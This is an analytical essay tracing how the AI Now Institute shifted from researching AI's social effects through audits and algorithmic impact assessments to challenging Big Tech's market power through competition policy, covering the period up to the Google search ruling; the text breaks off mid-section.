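# How the AI Now Institute's strategy moved from studying AI's social effects to challenging industry power

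## The founding strategy: research on AI's near-term social effects, 2016–2018

The AI Now Institute is a policy research organisation in New York. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it in 2017 to study what artificial intelligence was already doing in workplaces, courts, hospitals and schools. Its staff have since come to see the power of the largest US technology companies, known as Big Tech (usually Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft), as the underlying problem. This shift changed the institute's theory of change, its account of how its activities are supposed to lead to the outcome it wants.

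AI Now's early work centred on two tools, algorithmic audits and algorithmic impact assessments. An algorithmic audit, often done by outsiders, tests an automated system for error, bias or other harm. An algorithmic impact assessment is a public review of an automated system's likely effects, which an agency completes before using the system. AI Now's later work draws on antitrust, or competition policy, which is law and enforcement against monopolies, harmful mergers and unfair exclusion of rivals. It also draws on political economy, the study of how ownership, markets and political power shape one another.

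### From a White House symposium to an institute

AI Now was originally the name of a symposium held on 7 July 2016. The Obama White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and its National Economic Council held it with the Information Law Institute at New York University (NYU), as part of a White House initiative on the future of AI. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts spent the day in a closed workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, then joined a free public programme in the evening.

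The two chairs came from industry. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker had founded Google's Open Research Group. Both companies built the kind of system under discussion, and AI Now broke with corporate funding only later. Even so, Crawford spoke about power that evening. According to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), she told the audience the issues came down to who benefits from these systems, who decides how they work and who faces the risks. The panels were more practical, covering consent to the use of data, footage from police body cameras, and other decisions due in the next five to ten years.

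The second symposium took place at the MIT Media Lab. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report AI Now published the following spring, gives the date as 10 July 2017. By then the founders had lost their partner in government. In *AI Now 2017 Symposium*, the text of their opening talk, Crawford and Whittaker (2017) complained that White House work on AI policy had stalled under the Trump administration. In the same talk they launched the "AI Now Initiative", a New York research institute with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as its first partner. By October it was publishing as the AI Now Institute at NYU.

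### A field, then methods, then adoption

Crawford and Whittaker founded AI Now because they thought too little was known about AI's social effects. "Before we can know, we need to measure," they told an audience in 2017. AI Now's early mission statement survives on LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people and organisations. In it, the institute argued that schools, hospitals, courts and employers were adopting AI with minimal oversight and little research into its wider effects, and that there were "no agreed-upon methods to measure and assess" those effects. AI Now planned to be the hub of a new interdisciplinary field that would find ways to "measure, audit, analyze, and improve" the systems.

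For the research to change anything, agencies and companies then had to adopt the methods. This step is mostly implicit, and the mission statement includes no reason why they would take it. In its recommendations from these years, AI Now filled that gap by appealing to the institutions themselves.

Some of the recommendations aimed to remove legal obstacles to research. The 2016 report called on lawmakers to clarify or amend two US statutes, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Under both, outside researchers could break the law by testing a computer system without the owner's permission.

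A year later, the *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) made ten recommendations. The first was that public agencies in high-stakes fields such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education should stop using "black box" systems, which outsiders cannot inspect. At a minimum, such systems should be open to public auditing, testing and review. The report also recommended that companies run rigorous trials before releasing a system, to make sure it would not amplify bias and error, and publish the methods and results. It also called for strong standards for auditing systems already in use.

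The Houston school district, for example, bought software that used students' test scores to help decide which teachers to promote or dismiss. According to *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), no district employee could explain or reproduce the software's results, and when the teachers sued, the vendor fought to keep its workings secret. After the judge ruled that using the software could violate the teachers' constitutional right to due process, the district settled and agreed to abandon it. An audit before purchase might have exposed the problem without a lawsuit.

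None of the ten recommendations mentions monopoly or competition law, though AI Now had already noticed how few companies could build AI. According to extracts on Boing Boing, the 2016 report described training AI as "limited to a handful of large actors" because it took so much data and computing power. The report concluded only that investment in infrastructure and access to training data could "help even the playing field", and that companies could open their design process to other disciplines and to outside comment. The passage appeared among others on workers' legal protections, the right to contest automated decisions and the shortage of women in computer science. Industry concentration later became the basis of AI Now's whole strategy, but for two years it was a minor part of the argument. Even in December 2018, Whittaker and colleagues listed "a highly concentrated AI sector" as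 just one of five reasons for the growing gap between the people who profit from AI and the people it harms.

### The algorithmic impact assessment

The clearest product of the early strategy appeared in April 2018, when Reisman and colleagues proposed a procedure for public agencies that want to use automated decision systems. They modeled it on environmental law, which requires US federal agencies to assess how a proposed action would affect the human environment and report the findings in an impact statement. Reisman and colleagues conceded that these statements had by no means ended environmental damage, but credited them with making agencies more sensitive to it and informing the public.

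Suppose that a school district wants software to score its teachers. Under the proposal it would go through these steps:

1. The district publishes its own definition of "automated decision system". The definition has to be wide enough to catch the scoring software and narrow enough to leave out a word processor's spell-checker.
2. It discloses the system, including its purpose, its reach, the internal rules for its use and the timetable for introducing it.
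3. It assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the people affected, talks with them, and explains how it will deal with any problems. It writes this up in enough detail for experts to scrutinise, with a non-technical summary for everyone else.
4. It publishes a plan for giving outside researchers access to the system soon after it goes live, for example within six months.
5. The public comments on all of this before the district commits itself.
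6. Anyone who thinks that the district hid a system or did a poor assessment can complain to an oversight body or, if the district will not fix the problem, go to court. A successful challenge could keep the system out of use.
7. The district repeats the exercise on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

Reisman and colleagues thought that outsiders could conduct many audits without the source code, using a system's inputs, its outputs and simple information about the algorithm. They also argued that a right to an explanation of decisions about oneself would not be enough. Their example was New York's "stop and frisk" policing, in which over 80 per cent of the people stopped were Black or Latino men, a pattern that an explanation of any single stop would not have revealed.

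European data protection law already required a related assessment for high-risk processing of personal data. The authors noted that those assessments also covered private companies, but that organisations did not share them with the public and outside researchers had no built-in role. AI Now's version covered only public agencies and relied on public disclosure. An agency would require its vendors to waive trade secrecy over anything to do with accountability, such as test results and evidence of unequal effects on different groups. The authors expected vendors to compete on openness, in "a race to the top". That is optimistic, and it assumes that agencies have enough suppliers to choose from, and enough bargaining power, to reject a secretive one.

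In 2018, AI Now's researchers already saw some of the weaknesses of audits, which the institute later rejected as a main remedy. Reisman and colleagues warned that outside auditing could become "an unfunded tax" on researchers and affected communities, while in-house auditors might be captured by the agencies they worked for. They suggested that legislators pay outside auditors or fund an independent oversight body. They also worried that agencies would treat the procedure as a formality, so they added the right to challenge, which, like the other safeguards, depended on a legislature willing to impose it.

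### What governments did with the idea

Canada came closest to the proposal. Since April 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before putting an automated decision system into production, publish the results and update them when the system changes. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, lists the employment and transportation agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the bodies that have completed these assessments.

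It is much less clear that Canada got the idea from AI Now. The name is the same and the aims are similar. Corriveau, a government lawyer advising the Treasury Board, described the Canadian assessment in a 2018 paper, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. Much like Reisman and colleagues, Corriveau wanted agencies to become better at evaluating their systems and wanted the results open to outside review, but the paper never mentions AI Now. Alex Benay, then the government's chief information officer, told a parliamentary committee that his officials had worked with "MIT and Oxford and other universities" (testimony on openparliament.ca). The government's official web page for the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* credits only "internal and external stakeholders". Shared sources could explain the similarity just as well. Impact assessments for privacy and the environment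 were decades old, and Reisman and colleagues themselves cited an earlier proposal by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst for "algorithmic impact statements" on predictive policing.

The two procedures also work differently. A Canadian official fills in a questionnaire, which now has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The score puts the system at one of four impact levels, which determines its requirements, such as how much peer review it needs. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) describes this as a checklist-style version of the idea. Corriveau mentions no comment period before a department commits itself and no way to challenge a poor assessment in court, the two parts AI Now had been counting on to ensure honest assessments. Canada's directive is evidence that the idea was workable in some form, but weak evidence of AI Now's influence.

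New York City is a better test of the strategy, because AI Now took part. In August 2017 James Vacca, a city council member, introduced a bill requiring agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and to let the public test those algorithms. City officials objected that the bill would be hard to implement, create security risks and help people game the systems. According to Richardson (2019), in *Confronting Black Boxes*, a later draft would have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system in use, but by December negotiators had removed all the disclosure duties and left only a task force to make recommendations. The council passed that version 47 to 0. It became law in January 2018, three months before AI Now published its own proposal, so the proposal cannot have inspired the law.

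Still, the task force was an obvious place to use the proposal. Its duties included deciding which systems needed oversight, how to find out whether a system harmed some groups more than others, and what to tell the public. Whittaker was a member. The task force first met in the summer of 2018 and spent most of the autumn and winter debating what counted as an automated decision system. At a council hearing on 4 April 2019, its chairs admitted that members had not agreed on a definition or reviewed any of the city's systems. One chair testified that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems, even for the task force. A week later AI Now published its own chart, which its staff had compiled from press reports and public documents.

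Mayor Bill de Blasio released the task force's final report on 19 November 2019. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) described its recommendations as advisory. De Blasio also created a new post, the Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, and a City Hall spokesperson said the officer would continue the work. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) reported that Rashida Richardson, AI Now's director of policy research, saw the post as a way for the city "to seem like they did something". A week after the release, another council member, Peter Koo, introduced a bill to require annual reporting on the city's systems, roughly the requirement the council had given up in negotiations two years earlier.

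Most of this history comes from an interested party's account, *Confronting Black Boxes*, a shadow report (a critical counterpart to an official one) that Richardson edited for AI Now. Whittaker endorsed it, as did more than twenty organisations that wanted stronger rules. But its most damaging facts are the chairs' own admissions at a public hearing. Members who repeatedly asked for information about the city's own systems did not get it, and the difficulty of the subject does not explain why. That difficulty may well have contributed to the poor result. According to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, the final report concluded that there were no quick answers on fairness and accountability, or even on the definition. AI Now had started from the premise that nobody had agreed methods for assessing these systems. In New York, the task force had a detailed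 method available, by one of its own members, but could not make the agencies disclose any systems to assess.

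## Why the strategy changed: from assessing systems to confronting Big Tech, 2018–2023

AI Now was looking beyond assessment methods before the New York task force failed. In December 2018, while the task force was still arguing over definitions, Whittaker and colleagues wrote that the evidence had settled whether AI systems cause harm, and that the next task was to address the harms. Most of their ten recommendations still fitted the founding strategy. They wanted outside experts to audit important systems and specialised agencies to regulate AI in their own fields, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. But they also called for more funding for lawsuits, labour organising and community participation, and protection for tech workers who organise, blow the whistle or refuse to work on a project.

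### Protest at Google

The 2018 report helps explain why AI Now had become interested in protest. Companies had answered their critics mainly with ethics codes, and Whittaker and colleagues found little sign that the codes worked. They cited an experiment in which telling engineers to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had no observed effect on their decisions. After Google published AI principles that ruled out technologies contravening human rights, journalists revealed that it was quietly building a censored search engine for China.

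Google's employees got further. In 2018 they protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and in June the company said it would abandon the work. In November about 20,000 of them walked out over sexual harassment, discrimination and unequal pay. Within a week Google stopped forcing employees to take sexual harassment claims to private arbitration, and Facebook, eBay and Airbnb soon did the same. This met only a small part of the organisers' demands, but it was a binding change at several large companies. Whittaker helped organise the walkout, so her report's assessment of it was hardly neutral.

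Whittaker's position at Google did not last. In April 2019 she and a colleague, Claire Stapleton, accused the company of retaliating against them in an internal letter, which Kowitt (2019) obtained and reported on in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*. Whittaker wrote that she could stay only if she abandoned her work on AI ethics, including her work at AI Now. Google denied retaliating and said it often gave employees new assignments.

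Whittaker left Google in July. In her farewell note, *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*, she wrote that her presence "at the table" had been more about the appearance of an inclusive debate than about solving the company's problems. She also wrote that "centralized power rarely concedes without collective action", and added in an endnote that only a handful of companies had the data and computing power to build AI at scale. Both ideas became central to AI Now's strategy, though here she was expressing only her own view as a departing employee.

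AI Now's public events changed too. The White House had co-hosted the first symposium, but the speakers at the October 2019 symposium included Brooklyn tenants fighting their landlord's facial recognition system, the head of a taxi drivers' union and an organiser of Amazon warehouse workers. In their opening talk, *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI*, Crawford and Whittaker (2019) argued that fixing bias would not make facial recognition acceptable, because even a perfectly accurate system would do the most harm to the people police already watch most. They credited San Francisco's ban on the technology, the first of its kind, to a campaign led by groups such as Media Justice.

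That December, Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) studied these coalitions and their tactics in *AI Now 2019 Report*. According to an extract in The Next Web's *AI Now 2019 report slams government use of facial recognition, biased AI* (2019), they concluded that community groups, workers, journalists and researchers, not corporate ethics statements, had done most to make companies and governments set limits on AI. Their twelve recommendations included a ban on affect recognition (software that claims to read emotions from faces) in important decisions, and a halt to facial recognition in sensitive settings. They still supported impact assessments, which they wanted to extend to climate, health and the displacement of residents. None of the recommendations mentions competition law.

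### From research to the Federal Trade Commission

Whittaker (2021) gave the fullest early statement of the institute's later argument in *The Steep Cost of Capture*. She argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies controlled, and owed little to scientific breakthroughs. As a result, she said, academics who wanted to study modern AI depended on those companies. She compared the industry's influence over AI research to the US military's influence over science during the Cold War, when dissenting researchers faced punishment.

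If she was right, the industry could shape what researchers studied and what the public learned. The founding strategy of building a research field would then not be enough while the companies under study held the resources the field needed.

The essay appeared in the November–December 2021 issue of the magazine *interactions*. That November, Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West went to advise the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its chair, Lina Khan, was a leading critic of Big Tech's market power. The FTC described their team as an "informal AI Strategy Group" that would work with its technologists and policy staff. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) described the appointments as a likely sign that the agency would pay closer attention to technologies such as facial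 recognition. The appointments also put AI Now's leaders inside an agency that could sue companies and challenge mergers.

While they were there, AI Now became independent of NYU, a change it dates to mid-2022. The institute says it accepts no money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it aims to hold accountable. Foundations pay for its work, mostly through general support not tied to particular projects. Kak and West now run it as co-executive directors, with Whittaker as chief advisor. Refusing corporate money removes an obvious conflict of interest for an organisation whose founders had worked at Google and Microsoft, although foundations can have their own preferences.

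AI Now named two of these events as influences on its new agenda in its April 2023 report, *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*. It wrote that working in government had "helped clarify the path" ahead, and that the release of ChatGPT, in its staff's last month at the FTC, had underscored the need to deal with AI's present effects. A third influence, evident throughout the report, was years of watching companies weaken proposed rules by supporting milder ones.

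Other causes can only be inferred. AI Now does not attribute the change to Whittaker's break with Google or to the failure in New York, but both are consistent with it. In each case, people who had evidence and were included in the discussions could not get a powerful institution to act on that evidence. Khan plausibly influenced the change too, since the 2023 report cites a 2014 article on market structure and political power that she wrote with the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout. Neither the FTC nor ChatGPT converted AI Now to a new view, because Whittaker had already made the core argument in 2019 and developed it in 2021. The FTC period probably did more to show her and her colleagues which legal tools they could use.

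### The argument of the 2023 report

Kak and West, the report's authors, began from what AI needs. In their account, Big Tech's dominance rests on three advantages:

- **Data.** Companies that have watched the most people's behaviour for longest have an edge in building consumer products, and they buy other companies to extend it.
- **Computing power.** Training and running large models takes scarce chips, data centres and a small pool of skilled workers. Even Microsoft was rationing hardware among its own AI teams in 2023.
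- **Geopolitical favour.** Talk of a race with China turns AI companies into national assets, which governments then want to help and hesitate to restrain.

The second premise is that a handful of companies hold all three. Kak and West called AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", because the start-ups rented servers from the large companies and generally competed to be bought by one. The large companies could also use their control against rivals. Microsoft, for example, had threatened to cut off customers' access to Bing's search data if they used it to build competitors to GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Microsoft used in its own products.

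Kak and West's third premise connects this concentration to the harms AI Now had been documenting since 2016. They trace surveillance, manipulation, discrimination and inequality in many fields to Big Tech's business practices. Smaller companies copy those practices, as when Google and Facebook made advertising based on personal data the standard business model of the internet. Other industries and governments also rely on the same few suppliers, so one failure spreads widely. When part of Amazon's cloud went down in 2017, so did several hospital systems. They conclude that policy should target the companies' power, since correcting one harmful system at a time leaves the source of the harm in place.

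This third premise is the weakest. Some of AI Now's own best cases had little to do with Big Tech. Houston's teacher-scoring software came from SAS, a statistics company. Michigan's state government installed a system called MiDAS to detect benefits fraud and dismissed its fraud detection staff to save money. Crawford and Whittaker reported that MiDAS was wrong 93 per cent of the time and falsely accused more than 40,000 people. Breaking up Google would not have helped the people MiDAS accused. Kak and West partly allowed for this by calling the focus on Big Tech "a useful prioritization exercise", which is easier to defend than the claim that one cause lies behind nearly everything. An organisation with few staff may reasonably start with the companies that influence the most others, but it still needs another remedy for a state government that wants to cut costs.

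### Four priorities

From this argument Kak and West drew four strategic priorities.

The first was to shift the burden of proof to companies. A company would have to show that its product does no harm before releasing it, much as drug makers must, instead of leaving the public to find the harm afterwards. They also wanted bright-line rules, which would make some uses illegal whatever the company could show. Their main example was emotion recognition at work, because they considered the science bogus and the purpose unethical even if the technology worked.

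Kak and West also wanted advocates to stop treating privacy, competition and labour as separate subjects. They argued that Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to limit tracking by other companies, would strengthen Google's own ability to collect data while weakening its competitors, so a nominal gain for privacy would harm both privacy and competition. By contrast, a law limiting data collection benefits the public by protecting privacy, shrinking the large tech companies' data advantage and making some AI systems impossible to build. Italy's privacy regulator had just used data protection law to ban ChatGPT.

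The third priority was to notice when industry had taken over a reform, and to change course. As calls grew to ban facial recognition, several companies went from opposing regulation to supporting weak versions of it. With Microsoft's backing, Washington State passed a law that required audits and consultation, although many advocates had wanted to ban police use of the technology.

Finally, Kak and West wanted a theory of change that did not depend on legislation alone. They thought political stalemates were inevitable, so campaigns needed ways to keep going through them. They pointed to worker organising, which they considered one of the most effective ways of changing company practice, and to the long campaigns of the climate movement. They also described how the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a group of Catholic nuns, had used shareholder proposals to press Microsoft over human rights,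 facial recognition and lobbying.

### The turn against audits

Kak and West broke most sharply with the founding strategy in their recommendation to "displace audits as the primary policy response to harmful AI". They made the same criticism of impact assessments, AI Now's best-known proposal, and of rules giving researchers access to company data.

Kak and West accepted that independent testing had produced crucial evidence of harm, but they objected to building policy around it. If the law relies on outsiders to find problems, a company can release a product and wait for someone else to prove it is dangerous. Auditors also had no agreed standards or even definitions of risk and harm, yet firms were already selling audits. Lawmakers who had passed an audit requirement might feel they had dealt with the issue, as in Washington State. Kak and West would have welcomed audits alongside firm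 prohibitions, but they saw a stream of proposals that centred on audits and included no prohibitions.

Kak and West supported this argument by comparing AI to finance. A large bank's decisions, like a large AI company's, can affect the whole economy in ways that are hard to predict, and the poorest communities suffer most when things go wrong. They argued that, after repeated crises, most people now agree that financial firms must show they are controlling their risks and obeying the rules, and they wanted the same requirement for AI.

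The comparison with finance also supports the case for audits. Financial firms meet their burden of proof partly by having independent auditors check their accounts. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress kept audits and in 2002 created a public board to supervise the auditors. If AI companies had to prove that their products were safe, someone outside the company would also have to check the proof.

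Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a co-author of AI Now's 2019 report, has supplied much of the evidence for this view. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), she and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini retested facial analysis software from three companies that had done badly in an earlier public audit, especially at identifying the gender of darker-skinned women. Although no law had forced them to improve, all three had released new versions, which cut error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, misidentified the gender of 31 and 23 per cent of those women, respectively.

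Raji and three other researchers then examined how audits work in finance, health and environmental regulation. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), they agreed with AI Now that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable. But they attributed this to design flaws that a legislature can fix, such as auditors who lack independence or access to the system, and findings that nobody has to act on.

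AI Now has a good answer to the first study. Making facial recognition more accurate also makes it a better surveillance tool, and an audit of error rates cannot determine whether the police should have it. A ban makes sense for such a product, but few people would want to ban software used to decide who gets a loan or a hospital appointment, and regulators will need reliable tests for it. The two sides are closer than AI Now's wording suggests. They disagree mostly about politics, particularly whether an audit law is a step towards stronger rules or a way for companies to avoid them. Washington's law supports AI Now's fear, but it is a single case.

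### What AI Now thought it had achieved by 2023

AI Now was modest about its part in the victories it described. Kak and West credited the facial recognition bans to local communities that had pressured officials, and the public's growing distrust of tech companies to workers, journalists and advocacy groups. They did not claim that an AI Now report had led to any particular ban. They also did not treat the bans as a complete success, and one article they cited was headlined "Face Recognition Is Being Banned—But It's Still Everywhere".

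They were more confident about research. They thought there was now "abundant" evidence of the problems with AI and the companies behind it, enough to move from diagnosing harms to acting on them. In effect, they declared the first half of the founding strategy finished. But Whittaker and colleagues had said much the same in 2018, so growing evidence cannot explain why AI Now changed its approach when it did.

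The FTC posts were the clearest outside sign of influence. The 2023 report presents them as recognition of AI's growing importance to digital markets. On its website, the AI Now Institute goes further and calls the invitation "an honor that recognized the significance of the organization's work". The appointments show that Khan valued these people's advice, but not whether it changed any FTC decisions.

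### Is there "no AI without Big Tech"?

The 2023 report's central claim, "There is no AI without Big Tech," is much truer of data centres than of AI models.

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The figure includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, and Oracle is not usually considered Big Tech. Even so, spending on this scale suggests that Kak and West did not exaggerate the importance of computing power.

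Their predictions about the start-ups were less accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic have not been acquired, and their models compete with Google's for the top position. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Chinese developers are a different kind of exception. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best downloadable American model, from Amazon, was about six months behind.

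In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, AI Now argued that start-ups "are still dependent on the cloud and computing infrastructures of Big Tech firms". Microsoft had backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had backed Anthropic. The large companies also controlled most of the routes to customers, and AI Now believed this was why OpenAI had offered to buy Google's Chrome browser if a court forced a sale.

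Anthropic's accounts largely support this. The company had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. But AI Now also wrote in 2025 that no profitable use of the technology was on the horizon, and Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. The answer works less well for Kimi, a downloadable model. It still needs powerful hardware, but its users can choose where to run it, and no American company can withdraw it.

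Cloud companies can also depend on AI developers. Companies that have promised trillions of dollars for data centres need customers to fill them, and this spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. A customer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic has some bargaining power over its suppliers. It would also still have power over the public if every cloud company treated it fairly, so a policy aimed only at the older companies would miss part of the concentration of power that AI Now set out to challenge.

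## The competition-policy campaign and its results, 2023–2025

Four months after the 2023 report, AI Now had a policy programme to go with it. Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) was the joint work of AI Now, the campaign group Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group. The three groups thought governments were trusting AI companies to regulate themselves, and they proposed three principles instead:

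1. Enforce the laws that already exist. Discrimination, consumer protection and competition law all apply to AI, and the groups saw the companies' calls for a new AI agency as a delaying tactic.
2. Write bright-line rules that regulators can apply easily. The framework would ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, facial recognition in public places, and fully automated hiring and firing.
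3. Make companies prove at every stage that their systems do no harm. The groups compared this to drug approval, where only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market.

AI Now still supported audits, in addition to the bans and the approval process. Under the third principle, independent auditors with full access would check systems every year after release.

Most of this needed new legislation, and AI Now had just written that legislative stalemates were inevitable. Only the first principle could work straight away. Competition law looked promising because Lina Khan still ran the FTC and the Justice Department was already suing Google.

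### The competition rules

The 2023 framework contained only a few competition rules. The AI Now Institute's 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, expanded them into a much longer list.

The most drastic proposal is structural separation, which bars a company from owning businesses at two levels of a supply chain. A cloud company that also sells AI models has a reason to treat rival developers badly, and those rivals may have no other provider. The 2023 version would have stopped the dominant cloud providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) from holding any stake in large-scale commercial AI. AI Now pointed out that the US had imposed similar separations on railways, banks and telephone companies. By 2025 it also wanted to make Big Tech spin off its cloud businesses and to bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. Another rule would keep model developers out of "other markets related to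 AI". Read literally, it could stop OpenAI from selling a chatbot built on its own model.

AI Now also wanted competition authorities to review partnerships between cloud companies and start-ups before they took effect. The review would cover deals paid for in cloud credits, deals too small to trigger reporting rules, and "acqui-hires", in which a company hires a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up. AI Now also wanted to bar people from sitting on the boards of both partners.

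Other rules deal with self-preferencing, where a company favours its own products on a platform that its rivals also need. Under these rules, a cloud provider could not give favoured customers better terms, use data from hosting its customers to compete with them, or punish them for building rival products. AI Now had criticised an example of such punishment in 2023, when Microsoft threatened to cut off access to Bing's data.

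The last measure would require a company that trained a model on unlawfully obtained data to delete both the data and the model. This is the best-tested measure on the list. The FTC had already imposed it on the photo app Everalbum and on Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, and AI Now notes that the remedy dates from the first Trump administration. But destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would be a far heavier penalty than either of those companies faced, and the developer would fight it much harder.

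### Why merger review missed Microsoft and OpenAI

Merger law mostly applies when one company takes control of another, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had no obvious moment when that happened. Microsoft first invested in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, without buying the company. In return it received a share of future profits, the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products and, for several years, the role of exclusive cloud provider.

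The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took more than a year to decide whether it could review the partnership. UK law recognises several degrees of control, and moving from a lower degree to a higher one can count as a merger. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained "material influence", the lowest degree, in 2019 but had not since acquired actual control. The CMA therefore had no merger to review and never ruled on whether the partnership harmed competition.

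Under AI Now's rules, an authority would have examined the partnership before it took effect in 2019, and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's cloud would have been sufficient grounds. Structural separation would have gone further, allowing Microsoft to rent servers to OpenAI but not to own a share of the company or sell its own models.

An early review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI might well have changed nothing, because in 2019 OpenAI was a research lab with hardly any revenue and few regulators would have foreseen ChatGPT. Structural separation would not have required that foresight, but it would have cut OpenAI off from one of the few investors able to supply so much computing power. The partnership has since become more like ordinary ownership, with Microsoft receiving about 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company in an October 2025 restructuring.

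### The EU AI Act

AI Now's most successful request concerned general regulation rather than competition. The European Commission's draft AI Act based duties on a system's intended use, so it largely exempted the developers of general-purpose AI (models with many possible uses). A company that used such a model to screen job applicants, for example, would have been responsible for faults that only the developer could fix.

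Kak, West and researchers from several other organisations published a brief against this exemption, with more than 50 signatories. AI Now's 2025 report dates the brief to 2021, but the report's footnote gives 13 April 2023, the day *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) covered its release. The earlier date would wrongly put AI Now ahead of both ChatGPT and the European governments.

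The final Act imposes duties on the developers of general-purpose models, as the brief had asked. But the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, had already moved toward such duties in December 2022, and the brief recommended the Council's definition. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that the Council left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later, after heavy lobbying by Big Tech, and that the European Parliament had been debating the subject since the summer of 2022.

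ChatGPT probably mattered more than any brief. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament adopted stronger rules in June 2023. France, Germany, Italy and Spain resisted its approach that autumn, and negotiators reached a compromise in December after a 36-hour session. West said the discussions behind the brief had begun before ChatGPT, but acknowledged that excitement over generative AI had made the issue more visible. The brief may have helped Parliament's negotiators by showing that independent experts rejected the industry's position, but it is hard to credit it with more than that.

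The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, order changes and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). But it may not have enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

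### Inquiries that led to little enforcement

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had gained some influence over their partners' decisions, and that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that this could make it harder for developers to switch providers, but they did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

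This was close to AI Now's analysis, and its leaders had advised Khan. But they had left the FTC about a year before the inquiry began, and Khan hardly needed outside advice to be interested in deals this large. She left the agency soon after the report appeared.

Competition authorities in several countries had similar concerns. In July 2024 the FTC, the Justice Department, the CMA and the European Commission warned in a joint statement that companies could use partnerships and investments to undermine competition. The statement created no new duties, and nothing on record ties it to AI Now. Competition authorities had their own research to draw on, such as the studies of the cloud market that the Dutch and Japanese authorities published in 2022, before AI Now set out its new agenda.

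In 2025 AI Now called the new attention promising but wrote that much of it had "failed to materialize into concrete enforcement action and legislative change". It blamed narrow legal tests, such as those that let Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI avoid review, and authorities that examined one market at a time. The CMA had published a diagram of five large companies' presence across the whole AI supply chain but had then done little to limit it.

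AI Now also blamed lobbying, which presented any intervention as a threat to innovation and to the national interest. It pointed out that Microsoft announced a huge investment in British computing soon after the CMA had allowed it to buy the games company Activision and had opened an investigation into the cloud market. AI Now saw the investment as a way to discourage further action. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but Microsoft also needed data centres.

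In the United States, the courts have been at least as big an obstacle. After a federal judge in Virginia refused to break up Google's advertising technology business, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counted three attempts by the Justice Department and the FTC to break up major technology companies, all unsuccessful. Cases against Amazon and Apple have yet to go to trial. Even with determined agencies, a programme that relies on structural separation probably needs new legislation.

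### The Google search case

The best-known of those defeats came in a case the Justice Department brought in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, largely by paying browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks to make it the only default search engine. By 2021 the payments had reached $26.3 billion a year.

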